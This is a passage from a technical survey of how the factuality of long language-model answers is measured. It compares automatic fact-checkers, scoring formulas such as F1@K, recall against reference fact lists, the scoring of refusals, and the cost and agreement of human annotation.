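SAFE did little better than guessing, but the comparison may be unfair. It made exactly one search per claim, so Wang and colleagues seem to have run it without the repeated searching it was designed to do. SAFE also splits sentences very finely, and a whole sentence failed if any one of its claims was rejected.

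On the sentences that VeriScore, FaStfact and ElementCheck all covered, FaStfact's balanced accuracy was 65.1%, about nine points below VeriScore's, even though the labels came from annotators who had reviewed FaStfact's output. Skipping searches therefore seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, at least with GPT-4o-mini.

With GPT-5.1, a stronger model, FaStfact's average rose to 69.9% but VeriScore's fell to 61.5%. The sentences covered also changed, which accounts for an unknown part of these differences.

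### Why "unsupported" does not mean false

VeriScore defines its verdicts in terms of the parts of a claim. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts: the founding, the year and the place. A claim is supported if the search results support every part and contradict none. It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part and no result supports that part. It is inconclusive if the results neither support nor contradict some part, or if some results support a part and others contradict it.

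Three annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims from a wide range of model answers, using only the search results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive because evidence was missing | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive because results conflicted | 7 | 2.2% |

All three annotators labelled 50 of the claims. They were unanimous on 82%, and two of the three agreed on another 14%. So people can apply the definitions fairly consistently, but their agreement is mostly about whether the search results are sufficient, not whether the claim is true.

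Song and colleagues merged the last three groups into "unsupported" because few claims were contradicted. Only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged group had evidence against them. If all the inconclusive claims were true, about 97% of the 320 claims would be true, but the measured precision would still be 55%.

Further searching often doesn't settle these claims. Song and colleagues rechecked 15 inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to verify, and the Angular claim was true. More searching on the other 12 produced only weak evidence against one of them, a claim that chemical reactions slow down as a battery discharges.

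The proportion of unsupported claims that are false varies widely by subject. Wan and colleagues' annotators, who could search for more evidence themselves, found that evidence refuted 64% of the unsupported claims in biographies but only 18% of those in answers to experts' questions.

Technical failures can also cause claims to be marked unsupported. Wan and colleagues used FaStfact to rank 13 models, and their figures suggest that the search step failed or never ran for the bottom six. For these models, the share of supported claims nearly equals the share that FaStfact settled from memory. Checking an answer also cost under half a cent on average, compared with 3 to 18 cents for the other models. Searching apparently confirmed almost no claims, so nearly every claim that needed evidence counted against the model.

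This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters. Wan and colleagues found this result interesting. Counting refuted claims separately from claims without evidence would have made the problem easy to notice.

### How checkers go wrong

Checkers often miss evidence when a claim connects two facts. One answer included the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore marked this claim unsupported because none of the search snippets mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. A historian might know which book to check, but a search for the whole sentence is unlikely to find it.

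Sources can also conflict. FaStfact's instructions to the model include the claim that *The Simpsons* depicts Lenny and Carl as a gay couple. The article supplied as evidence describes many hints that they are a couple but also mentions that both have had mistresses. FaStfact gives claims with conflicting evidence a separate label but still counts them as unsupported in its score. Rajendhran and colleagues found that conflicting passages can make verdicts on the same claim flip.

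Facts change, and search engines tend to return the current version. One claim in Song and colleagues' study concerned the aims of Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab. Most of the search results described Stanford's Behavior Design Lab, which seems to be the same lab under a newer name. All three annotators marked the claim as inconclusive because only one result mentioned a lab by the old name.

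Human annotators, like models, can have trouble telling apart people who share all or part of a name. For the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, one search result was a Wikipedia article about a Jessica Barboza born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, and another was about a Jessica Barboza from São Paulo. The three annotators gave three different verdicts. In another case, an annotator accepted a claim about the writer Luis Guillermo Rivera because of a page about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre.

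A source may contain the same error as the answer. FaStfact took its table of smartphone sales from a web page that also contains the claim that manufacturers shipped 43 billion phones in 2023, more than five for every person on Earth. The figure in the table is 1.34 billion. If a model repeated the larger figure, a checker that retrieved only that sentence would probably accept it. Finding the same figure on a second site would add little evidence, because websites often copy from each other.

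Finally, a checker that relies on memory can accept a false claim without looking for evidence. FaStfact would have accepted the wrong year for Malinowitz's death if it had ignored its checking model's low confidence. A confidence threshold can't catch errors that the checking model makes with high confidence, and the model that wrote the answer may well make the same errors if it was trained on similar text. This could be one reason FaStfact gave biographies scores that were too high.

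Xie and colleagues found that models were sometimes also overconfident in rejecting claims, judging them too strictly. They tested versions of FIRE that require at least one or two searches before a verdict. This reduces the model's reliance on memory but gives up some of FIRE's savings.

### Testing checkers with corrected labels

Some apparent checker errors are mistakes in the human labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example includes a document, so the checker only has to judge whether the document supports a statement. They had already removed about 42% of the original examples because a language model classified the statements as too vague or otherwise impossible to verify.

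Four language models judged every example to find mistakes in the human labels. When at least one model disagreed with the label, three further model-based checks assessed its reasoning. People then reviewed the remaining 344 examples, which took about four minutes each.

The reviewers concluded that the original label was wrong in 117 cases and the model was wrong in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous. In one of these, the document supported the statement only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported, which suggests that the original annotators often missed evidence in the document.

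Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the checkers. Scores here are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters, trained for fact-checking) | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 |
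| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth after the corrections. Its original position had depended partly on faulty labels, but the correction method probably also favours general language models. People reviewed a label only if one of the four models disputed it, so any mistake that all four shared stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

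The same selection affects the results on the ambiguous examples, where o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9 against the original labels. These examples were in the set because language models had disagreed with their labels, so a low score for another language model is to be expected. Seo and colleagues instead suspect that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved 11 of the 12 general models tested, and o1 with these examples did best overall. MiniCheck was much cheaper to run but did notably worse on statements that required combining several pieces of evidence.

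## Turning verdicts into a score

Suppose two models answer the same question. Answer A contains 10 claims, and the checker marks 9 as supported. Answer B contains 40 claims, and the checker marks 34 as supported. The scoring formula determines which answer ranks higher.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| F1@K, with K = 30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

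A scores slightly higher than B on precision. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if every claim in an answer is supported and 0 otherwise, so both answers score 0. B scores much higher on F1@K because it has 25 more supported claims than A. B also has five more unsupported claims, but these lower its score much less than being short lowers A's.

### F1@K and the choice of K

Google DeepMind's researchers introduced F1@K with their checker SAFE, to add a measure of recall to precision. If an answer has *C* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

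$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values.

VeriScore uses the same formula. Song and colleagues describe *S* as the number of supported claims, but their printed definition also divides that number by *C*. The extra division is presumably a mistake, because it would give answer B a precision of about 0.02.

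When *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*C* + *K*). An answer with exactly *K* claims therefore has an F1@K equal to its precision. Shorter answers score below their precision, and longer ones score above it unless their precision is already 1. The choice of *K* can therefore change which of two answers scores higher.

| K | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
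| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of question, as the median number of claims in the answers of all 16 models they tested. The median was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the test. If adding several wordy models raised *K* from 30 to 40, answer A's score would drop from 0.45 to 0.36. A value of *K* from one paper is also of little use in another that splits answers into smaller claims.

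On LongFact, the checker marked 90.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo-1106's claims as supported, but only 64.4% of those by Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model. Qwen's answers were about twice as long, however, and it scored higher on F1@K, 70.3 to 64.7. It seems odd for a model to score higher on factuality when more than a third of its claims lack support.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers, and that this is debatable when a question needs only a short one. They also tested such questions, for which *K* was 4, so a correct answer with a single claim would score only 0.40.

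The score also depends on when the averaging happens. VeriScore calculates F1@K for each answer and then takes the mean. Calculating F1@K from GPT-3.5's average precision and average recall instead would give 69.5, almost five points higher.

Wan and colleagues, who developed FaStfact, object that F1@K never penalises padding. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, a model can keep adding trivial true statements without lowering its score. They propose a different recall term:

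$$R_{K'} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\gamma\,|S-K'|}}$$

Here *K′* is the number of claims that human annotators find in that answer, and *γ* sets how quickly recall falls as *S* moves away from *K′*. If the annotators count the same claims as the checker, *S* is one less than *K′* for answer A and six less for answer B. A therefore scores higher than B on both precision and recall, whatever the value of *γ*.

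This removes the dependence on other models, but *K′* comes from the answer itself, so a one-sentence reply with a single true claim gets full recall, however much it leaves out. The new term helps catch a splitter that extracts too many or too few claims, but it doesn't measure how well an answer covers its subject.

### Recall against a list of facts

A more direct way to measure recall is to list the facts a good answer should contain and count how many the model's answer includes, but making that list is difficult.

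Liu and colleagues did this in two ways for FactRBench, which has 1,096 questions. For 649 questions from chatbot users, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B, and kept the claims that their checker supported. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. For these, they extracted facts from human-written answers with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words. They left out questions with many equally good answers, such as the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could write a complete list.

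The lists average about 71 facts for the chatbot questions and 64 for the Reddit ones. The two kinds of list gave very different results.

| Model | Helped write the chatbot lists | Recall, chatbot questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | yes | 68.4% | 13.8% |
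| Mistral-123B | no | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-24B | no | 61.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o's precision was only about four points lower on the Reddit questions, so a lack of knowledge can hardly explain its 61-point drop in recall. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of human answers. They also warn that the chatbot results may be inflated for models whose own answers supplied some of the facts. The comparison with Mistral-24B supports that warning, since GPT-4o led it by almost 16 points on the chatbot questions but trailed it by one on the Reddit questions.

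Both lists are biased. A model scores higher on the first if its answers resemble those of four particular models, and higher on the second if it includes whatever Reddit users happened to mention. Liu and colleagues also ran their checker on the Reddit answers but describe removing unsupported claims only from the chatbot lists. If such claims stayed in the Reddit lists, a popular mistake could count as something a good answer should contain.

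One of their examples shows why recall is still worth measuring. Asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1-70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, which was correct at the time but did not explain why. The reply scored 100% on precision and 33.72% on recall.

Even that recall looks too high for such a short reply. The smallest fraction that rounds to 33.72% is 29/86, so the reply would have to match at least 29 items on the list, and one sentence can't contain 29 separate facts. If the printed reply is complete, the list probably repeats the same few facts in different words. Including or omitting a single fact can then change an answer's recall a lot.

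In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) take the facts from documents instead. They retrieve pages about the question from Wikipedia, Google or the test's own sources, have a model extract the facts, and merge near-duplicates. The resulting lists are much shorter, averaging 11.4 facts for biographies and 7.4 for LongFact.

They tested six models and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and a set of general writing tasks, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision.

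Precision was surprisingly low, and no model exceeded 15% on biographies. Most of the rejected claims had no evidence for or against them in the retrieved pages, so the low scores are probably due to the limited evidence at least as much as to the models' mistakes.

The results also give some idea of how answer length affects scores. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, and its precision was ten points lower.

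### Who decides which facts matter

Precision and recall both weight every claim equally. Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and the answer says nine, then makes 20 correct claims about the eight planets. Its precision is about 95%, though it got the question wrong.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi et al., 2025) measured this problem on 6,733 questions, including 2,484 from WildHallucinations. GPT-4o answered each question, then made two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. It also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without considering whether the claim was true.

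The table shows precision for all claims and for vital claims alone. Single-answer questions ask for one particular fact, while open-ended ones include requests for a biography.

| Questions and claims counted | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended, all claims | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
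| Open-ended, vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

On single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision by 6 points and vital precision, which counts only vital claims, by 24. Most of the difference arises because vital precision is calculated over fewer claims. The answers averaged about 22 claims, of which only four or five were vital, so each vital claim has about five times as much weight in vital precision.

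In the unaltered answers to single-answer questions, the vital claims were ten points less accurate than the answer as a whole. Ordinary precision therefore overstates how well the models answer such questions, because correct background information outweighs mistakes in the part the user asked for.

Importance labels helped much less on open-ended questions. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in those answers, and it is unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more or less in a biography than their profession. Removing the key fact barely changed precision for either kind of question, because precision does not measure omissions. The removal lowered recall of the vital facts from 52% to 27% on single-answer questions.

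The alterations were not always clean. One falsified answer said Geronimo belonged to the "Sioux tribe" but still mentioned the Chiricahua Apache in the same sentence. Removing the key fact from single-answer responses also deleted about a quarter of their claims, far more than a single fact. GPT-4o both chose the key facts and labelled the vital claims, so the test mostly measures its consistency with itself. People who ask these questions might consider different facts important.

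Jafari and colleagues use numbers instead of labels. A model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (*r*) and salience (*s*), and the fact's weight is

$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts. With *α* and *β* both set to 1, a fact with two ratings of 5 has a weight of 2, one with two ratings of 3 has a weight of 1, and one with two ratings of 1 has a weight of 0. If a list has one fact with two 5s and two facts with two 3s each, an answer that covers only the first has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 50%.

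The paper finds that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list. However, its ratings for relevance and salience overlap. The paper defines salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the prompt describes it as how important the fact is for answering the question, which is close to the definition of relevance.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) avoids asking a model for its opinion. Several strong models answer the same question, and a fact's weight depends on how many of them mention it. Facts that every model mentions form the top layer of a pyramid, and facts that only one mentions form the bottom layer. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of claim *j*, precision becomes

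$$P_w = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{true}} w_j}{\sum_{\text{all } j} w_j}$$

Recall is the total weight of the answer's true claims divided by the total weight of the pyramid. A setting *γ* of at most 1 lowers the share of the pyramid's weight needed for full recall, because the models' answers contain redundant material. With *γ* = 0.8, an answer that covers 80% of the weight earns full recall.

Counting mentions is easy and repeatable, and facts that several models include are often central. But the method merges the models' claims without checking them, so a misconception that all the models share would get the highest weight. An invented detail would probably get little weight, because other models seldom invent the same one. A fabricated quotation could therefore lower an answer's score less than a wrong birth year, although it seems a test of hallucination should penalize the quotation more.

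Wanner and colleagues do not settle where weights should come from, but they suggest that the answer may depend on the topic and on what users want. None of these three methods takes its weights from users, so asking them would be the obvious next step.

### One error fails the whole answer

The all-or-nothing score needs no weights and no *K*, but it is very sensitive to length. If each of an answer's *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is *p<sup>n</sup>*. On the WildHallucinations entities that all of the top five models answered for, GPT-4o's precision was 95.1%. With about 27 claims per answer, this gives

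$$0.951^{27} \approx 26\%$$

The measured share was 39.7%. The other models whose claim counts are reliable also did much better than the formula predicts. (The claim counts are averages over all the entities that each model answered for.)

| Model | Precision | Claims per answer | Flawless answers, if errors were independent | Flawless answers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 26.7 | 26% | 39.7% |
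| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 21.8 | 24% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7% | 27.1 | 17% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.4% | 28.4 | 14% | 29.4% |

Varying answer lengths explain a little of this, because short answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If half of GPT-4o's answers had 17 claims and the other half 37, the predicted share would rise to 29%. The rest suggests that errors cluster in some answers, presumably those about subjects on which the model is weak. GPT-4o's flawed answers would then average about 2.2 unsupported claims, compared with 1.8 if errors were independent.

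Some of the clustering may come from the checker, which is likely to reject several true claims in the same answer when the stored pages contain little information.

False rejections compound in the same way. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, an answer with 27 claims, all true, passes only 58% of the time (0.98<sup>27</sup>).

A rate of 2% is realistic. The review by Zhao and colleagues implies that their checker wrongly rejected about 1.6% of GPT-4o's true claims and 3.8% of Llama-3-70B's, assuming it accepted no false ones. If these errors were independent, 35% of GPT-4o's perfect answers and 69% of Llama's would fail. The review was too small to reliably distinguish the two models, but it suggests that strict scores could be far too low. False acceptances raise scores, but an answer with several false claims passes only if the checker misses all of them.

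Wanner and colleagues reduce the problem by applying the all-or-nothing rule only to vital claims. On single-answer questions, this flagged 90% of the answers with a falsified key fact, but also 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those unaltered answers must have contained real mistakes, but the study had no human verdicts to show which flags were correct and which were the checker's errors.

### How to score a refusal

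A model can also decline to answer, and each formula treats this differently. Suppose a model is asked about 100 people and writes 30 claims whenever it answers. It would get 27 claims right for each of 50 people and 15 right for each of the other 50. It could answer for everyone or decline the 50 harder cases.

| Score | Answers for all 100 | Declines the 50 harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, excluding refusals | 70% | 90% |
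| F1@K, with K = 30 | 70% | 45% |
| All-or-nothing, with refusals as 0 | 0% | 0% |

Excluding refusals from the score rewards a model for declining hard subjects, which is how Claude 3 Haiku overtook GPT-4o on WildHallucinations. F1@K instead rewards guessing, because a refusal has no supported claims and scores 0, while an answer with one supported claim among 30 scores 0.03.

The effect can be very large. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used F1@K to compare models trained to abstain when likely to be wrong with models trained to leave out or soften only the doubtful parts of an answer. The scores are averages over five question sets.

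| Model | Original | Trained to abstain | Trained to omit or soften doubtful parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Luo and colleagues argue that declining whole questions is too crude for long answers, which usually contain some things the model knows. That seems right, and leaving out a doubtful date is surely better than refusing to write a biography. But much of the collapse in the middle column comes from the formula, which would give a refusal the same zero as an entirely false biography. These averages don't show whether the abstaining models made fewer false claims.

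Partial refusals also complicate scoring. If a model writes that it doesn't know when someone was born and then describes the person's career, a splitter that extracts only claims about the world will ignore the admission. Omitting the date raises precision if the model would have got it wrong, and lowers recall if the date is on the list. WildHallucinations' abstention detector instead counts the whole answer as a refusal if the first paragraph is one, even when useful information follows.

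A formula could place refusals between good and bad answers by subtracting points for unsupported claims. If each supported claim earned one point and each unsupported claim lost four, answering would beat refusing only when more than 80% of the claims were supported. Someone would still have to choose the penalty, and a penalty that is reasonable for questions about drug doses would be much too harsh for questions about films.

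## What human labels cost and how they are made

A scoring formula treats the verdict on each claim as correct. To find out how often a checker's verdicts are wrong, people have to check some of the same claims themselves. This costs from a few cents to several dollars per claim, depending on the claims' subject and how thoroughly people check them.

### Checking one claim by hand

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set for these checkers. Three people labeled its claims, which come from language models' answers. One of the claims is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money.

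An annotator first reads the question and the whole answer, then goes through up to ten web pages the researchers have already collected, stopping when one settles the claim. In this case, a page explains that ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing, so the verdict is "refuted". The annotator copies the link and the passage, marks the smallest part of the claim that would have to change to make it true, and labels the claim "main" because it directly answers the question. This takes about three minutes on average. Two other people check the same claim independently.

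Labelling takes much longer without prepared pages. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (Yuxia Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half to label, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. The team then built a tool that splits the answer into claims and suggests five passages for each, which cut the time for a short answer to between 15 and 30 minutes. These times include correcting false claims as well as judging them.

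The suggested passages were not enough for 222 of the 661 claims, so the annotators had to search further. Of those claims, 125 turned out to be true. If the annotators had relied on the tool alone, they would have lacked evidence for about a quarter of the true claims.

### The rules behind a label

Niwa and colleagues drew up a list of 1,397 allowed web domains before they searched for evidence. It covers Japanese government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations, plus sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in its articles on subjects such as politics and disasters. They left out blogs. They also left out two fact-checking sites, because a checker could copy a verdict published there. They kept at most ten allowed pages from the top 30 Google results for each claim.

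The list ensures that a known organisation is responsible for each page, but the page can still be wrong. For example, a company's own website counts as evidence about its products. The researchers also skipped PDFs to spare the annotators from reading very long documents. Official reports are often PDFs, so including them might well have settled some of the 559 claims for which the annotators found too little evidence.

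A project also has to choose a date for judging claims, because a claim about who runs a company can be true in January and false in June. Niwa and colleagues report that the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. They judge each claim as of the day they collected the evidence, such as 15 February 2026, and can give the checker that date. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers about politics and current events, uses the date on which the model wrote its answer. This is fairer to the model, because its answer can't reflect later changes. Either date works for testing a checker, as long as the checker is given that date.

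The rule for missing evidence has a large effect on the score. FActScore's annotators marked a claim as not supported if Wikipedia didn't mention it. NewsBench's experts call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise call it true. JSFactCheckBench has a separate label, "not enough information". Its annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough information, so the same verdicts can give three very different scores:

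| Treatment of claims without enough information | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported, as in FActScore | 53% |
| Leave them out | 79% |
| Count them as true, as in NewsBench | 86% |

JSFactCheckBench makes an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced the start of extreme heat. If none of the collected pages mentions such an announcement, the annotators mark the claim as supported. That seems reasonable for a major announcement but risky for a minor one, which ten pages could easily omit.

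### Settling disagreements

For FActScore, Min and colleagues had one person label most of the claims and a second person label a tenth of them again. In Factcheck-Bench, two people label each claim separately and then discuss their differences. If they cannot agree even with a third person's help, they discard the case.

Niwa and colleagues instead use a fixed rule to resolve disagreements between annotators. If one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim, that verdict overrides any number of "not enough information" labels, because it comes with a passage. If some annotators choose "supported" and others "refuted", the majority wins. The rule settled 98% of the claims, and two further annotators discussed the rest.

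This rule works well when evidence is hard to find. If each annotator has a 60% chance of finding the deciding passage, at least one of the three will find it 94% of the time, while a majority will find it only 65% of the time. But the rule also lets one careless annotator overrule two careful ones. If the pages do not settle a claim and each annotator has a 5% chance of mistaking a loosely related passage for proof, the final label will be wrong 14% of the time, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote. Some of the "supported" and "refuted" labels in JSFactCheckBench may therefore depend on one person's misreading.

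Two other people judged 50 of the claims again, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. They saw the passage that the original annotator had chosen, so this check could reveal a misreading but could not show whether the annotator had missed a better page.

### How six models did on JSFactCheckBench

Niwa and colleagues used 85 questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, based on misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models. A small model split the 170 answers into claims, and 1,913 claims remained after the researchers removed duplicates and garbled text.

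About a quarter of these are main claims, 65% are supplementary, and the rest are irrelevant to the question. If someone asks for the capital of Japan, "It is Tokyo" is a main claim and "It became the capital in 1869" is supplementary.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models the reference date in every test and left out 175 claims that were opinions or otherwise impossible to judge. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

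| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Whole page | Up to ten pages | Deciding passage, plus question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 | 0.334 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.350 |
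| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.352 |

Every model did best when given just the deciding passage. Among the tests with evidence for the claim alone, every model did worst when it had to choose among several pages. The gap between the best and worst models triples between these two tests, from 0.08 to 0.25, when the models don't know the reference date. Niwa and colleagues stress this increase, but the gap grows only from 0.11 to 0.19 when the models know the date. Even the ten-page test is easier than real search, because the excerpts always include the passage that the annotators used.

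Also showing the models the question and the full answer affected the open models much more than the two commercial ones. LLM-jp-4 went from marking 54% of claims as supported to 93%, even though its instructions warned that the answer might be wrong. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the answer's own claims. It is therefore probably safer to give a small checker without special training a decontextualised claim than the whole answer.

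All six models were less accurate on main claims, which answer the question, than on supplementary ones. When given the whole page, Sonnet 5 judged 67.0% of main claims and 77.0% of supplementary claims correctly, and GPT-5.1 judged 70.7% and 74.7% correctly. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, but GPT-5.1 was significantly better on main claims. For three of the six models, including GPT-5.1, the difference between main and supplementary claims could be due to chance. Main claims may be harder because they deal with the rumour itself, and sources on it are more likely to be vague or to conflict.

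### What a label costs

FActScore's labels cost $4 per answer, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so they must have spent about 15 to 35 seconds on each claim. They could work this quickly because they could check most claims about a person against one Wikipedia article, and because each freelancer checked all three systems' biographies of the same person together.

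Labeling a claim in JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50, roughly 65 times as much as labeling one in a ChatGPT biography. Three people checked each claim instead of one, each took about nine times as long, and an hour of work cost around two and a half times as much. The researchers paid an annotation company about $50 an hour, so the annotators presumably earned less.

Medical claims can take longer still. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared conclusions written by AI systems with Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize the medical evidence on a question. Two doctors judged whether 129 facts from the AI systems' conclusions were correct, and whether those conclusions included 119 facts from the reviews. A third doctor settled disagreements. Each fact took about six minutes, even though the doctors had the review and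 did not need to search for evidence. If both doctors judged every fact, they spent about 50 hours on the 248 facts, not counting the third doctor's time.

These rates give a rough idea of what it would cost to label all of WildHallucinations by hand. The 118,785 answers Zhao and colleagues collected would cost about $475,000 to label at FActScore's rate of $4 each. Labeling the roughly 3.3 million claims in those answers would cost about $25 million at JSFactCheckBench's rate and take nearly 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 250 people.

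The lower estimate is probably too low, because many of the entities have no Wikipedia article and an annotator would have to read several web pages instead. The higher estimate assumes three judgments per claim, and with only one it would be about $8 million. Labeling every claim is unnecessary, and a random sample of 1,000 would cost $7,500 at the higher rate.

### Automatic labels for $50

In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to label 34,145 claims for about $50 in total, or 0.15 cents per claim. At that rate, labelling all of WildHallucinations would cost just under $5,000.

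Labeling MUCH was far easier than checking a long answer. MUCH is a set of short answers in four European languages for testing methods that estimate how confident a model is in each part of its answer. The answers average 24.5 tokens, and a simple program splits them at punctuation and common words, so many of the "claims" are sentence fragments. Each question comes with a Wikipedia page that contains the answer, and the two models were given three short passages from it. People could label about 350 fragments an hour, or one every ten seconds.

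Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it. This removed a quarter of the answers and 39% of the claims. On a sample of the remaining answers, two people agreed fairly well with the automatic labels (kappa of 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but better with each other (0.92).

The filter favours short answers. The discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims, twice as many as the 4.3 in the answers that were kept. Dentan and colleagues report 5.3 for the discarded answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering. The problem would be far worse with longer answers, which also rarely pass an all-or-nothing score. A benchmark built this way would consist mostly of short or easy answers.

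Agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is also weaker evidence than agreement between two people who search separately. Both models come from OpenAI and saw the same passages, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### What agreement between annotators measures

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even if the annotators are careless, because most claims in a typical answer are true. Two people who each mark 90% of claims as supported at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

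$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of claims and each mark 90% as supported, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If they each mark half the claims as supported, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with any number of annotators. Gwet's AC1, which Jung and colleagues report alongside kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to one label being much more common than the others. In the first example, AC1 would be 0.88, twice the kappa. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also name the statistic and give the share of each label.

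FActScore reports raw agreement, but its label shares allow a rough estimate of kappa if the claims with two labels were typical of the rest.

| What the annotators judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies against Wikipedia (FActScore) | 88–96% | about 0.73–0.93 (kappa, estimated) |
| Short fragments against Wikipedia (MUCH, before filtering) | – | 0.80 (kappa) |
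| Whether an AI conclusion includes a medical fact | 83.2% | 0.66 (kappa) |
| Whether a review supports a medical fact | 69.1% | 0.52 (kappa) |
| Claims about politics and current events (NewsBench) | – | 0.39 (alpha) |

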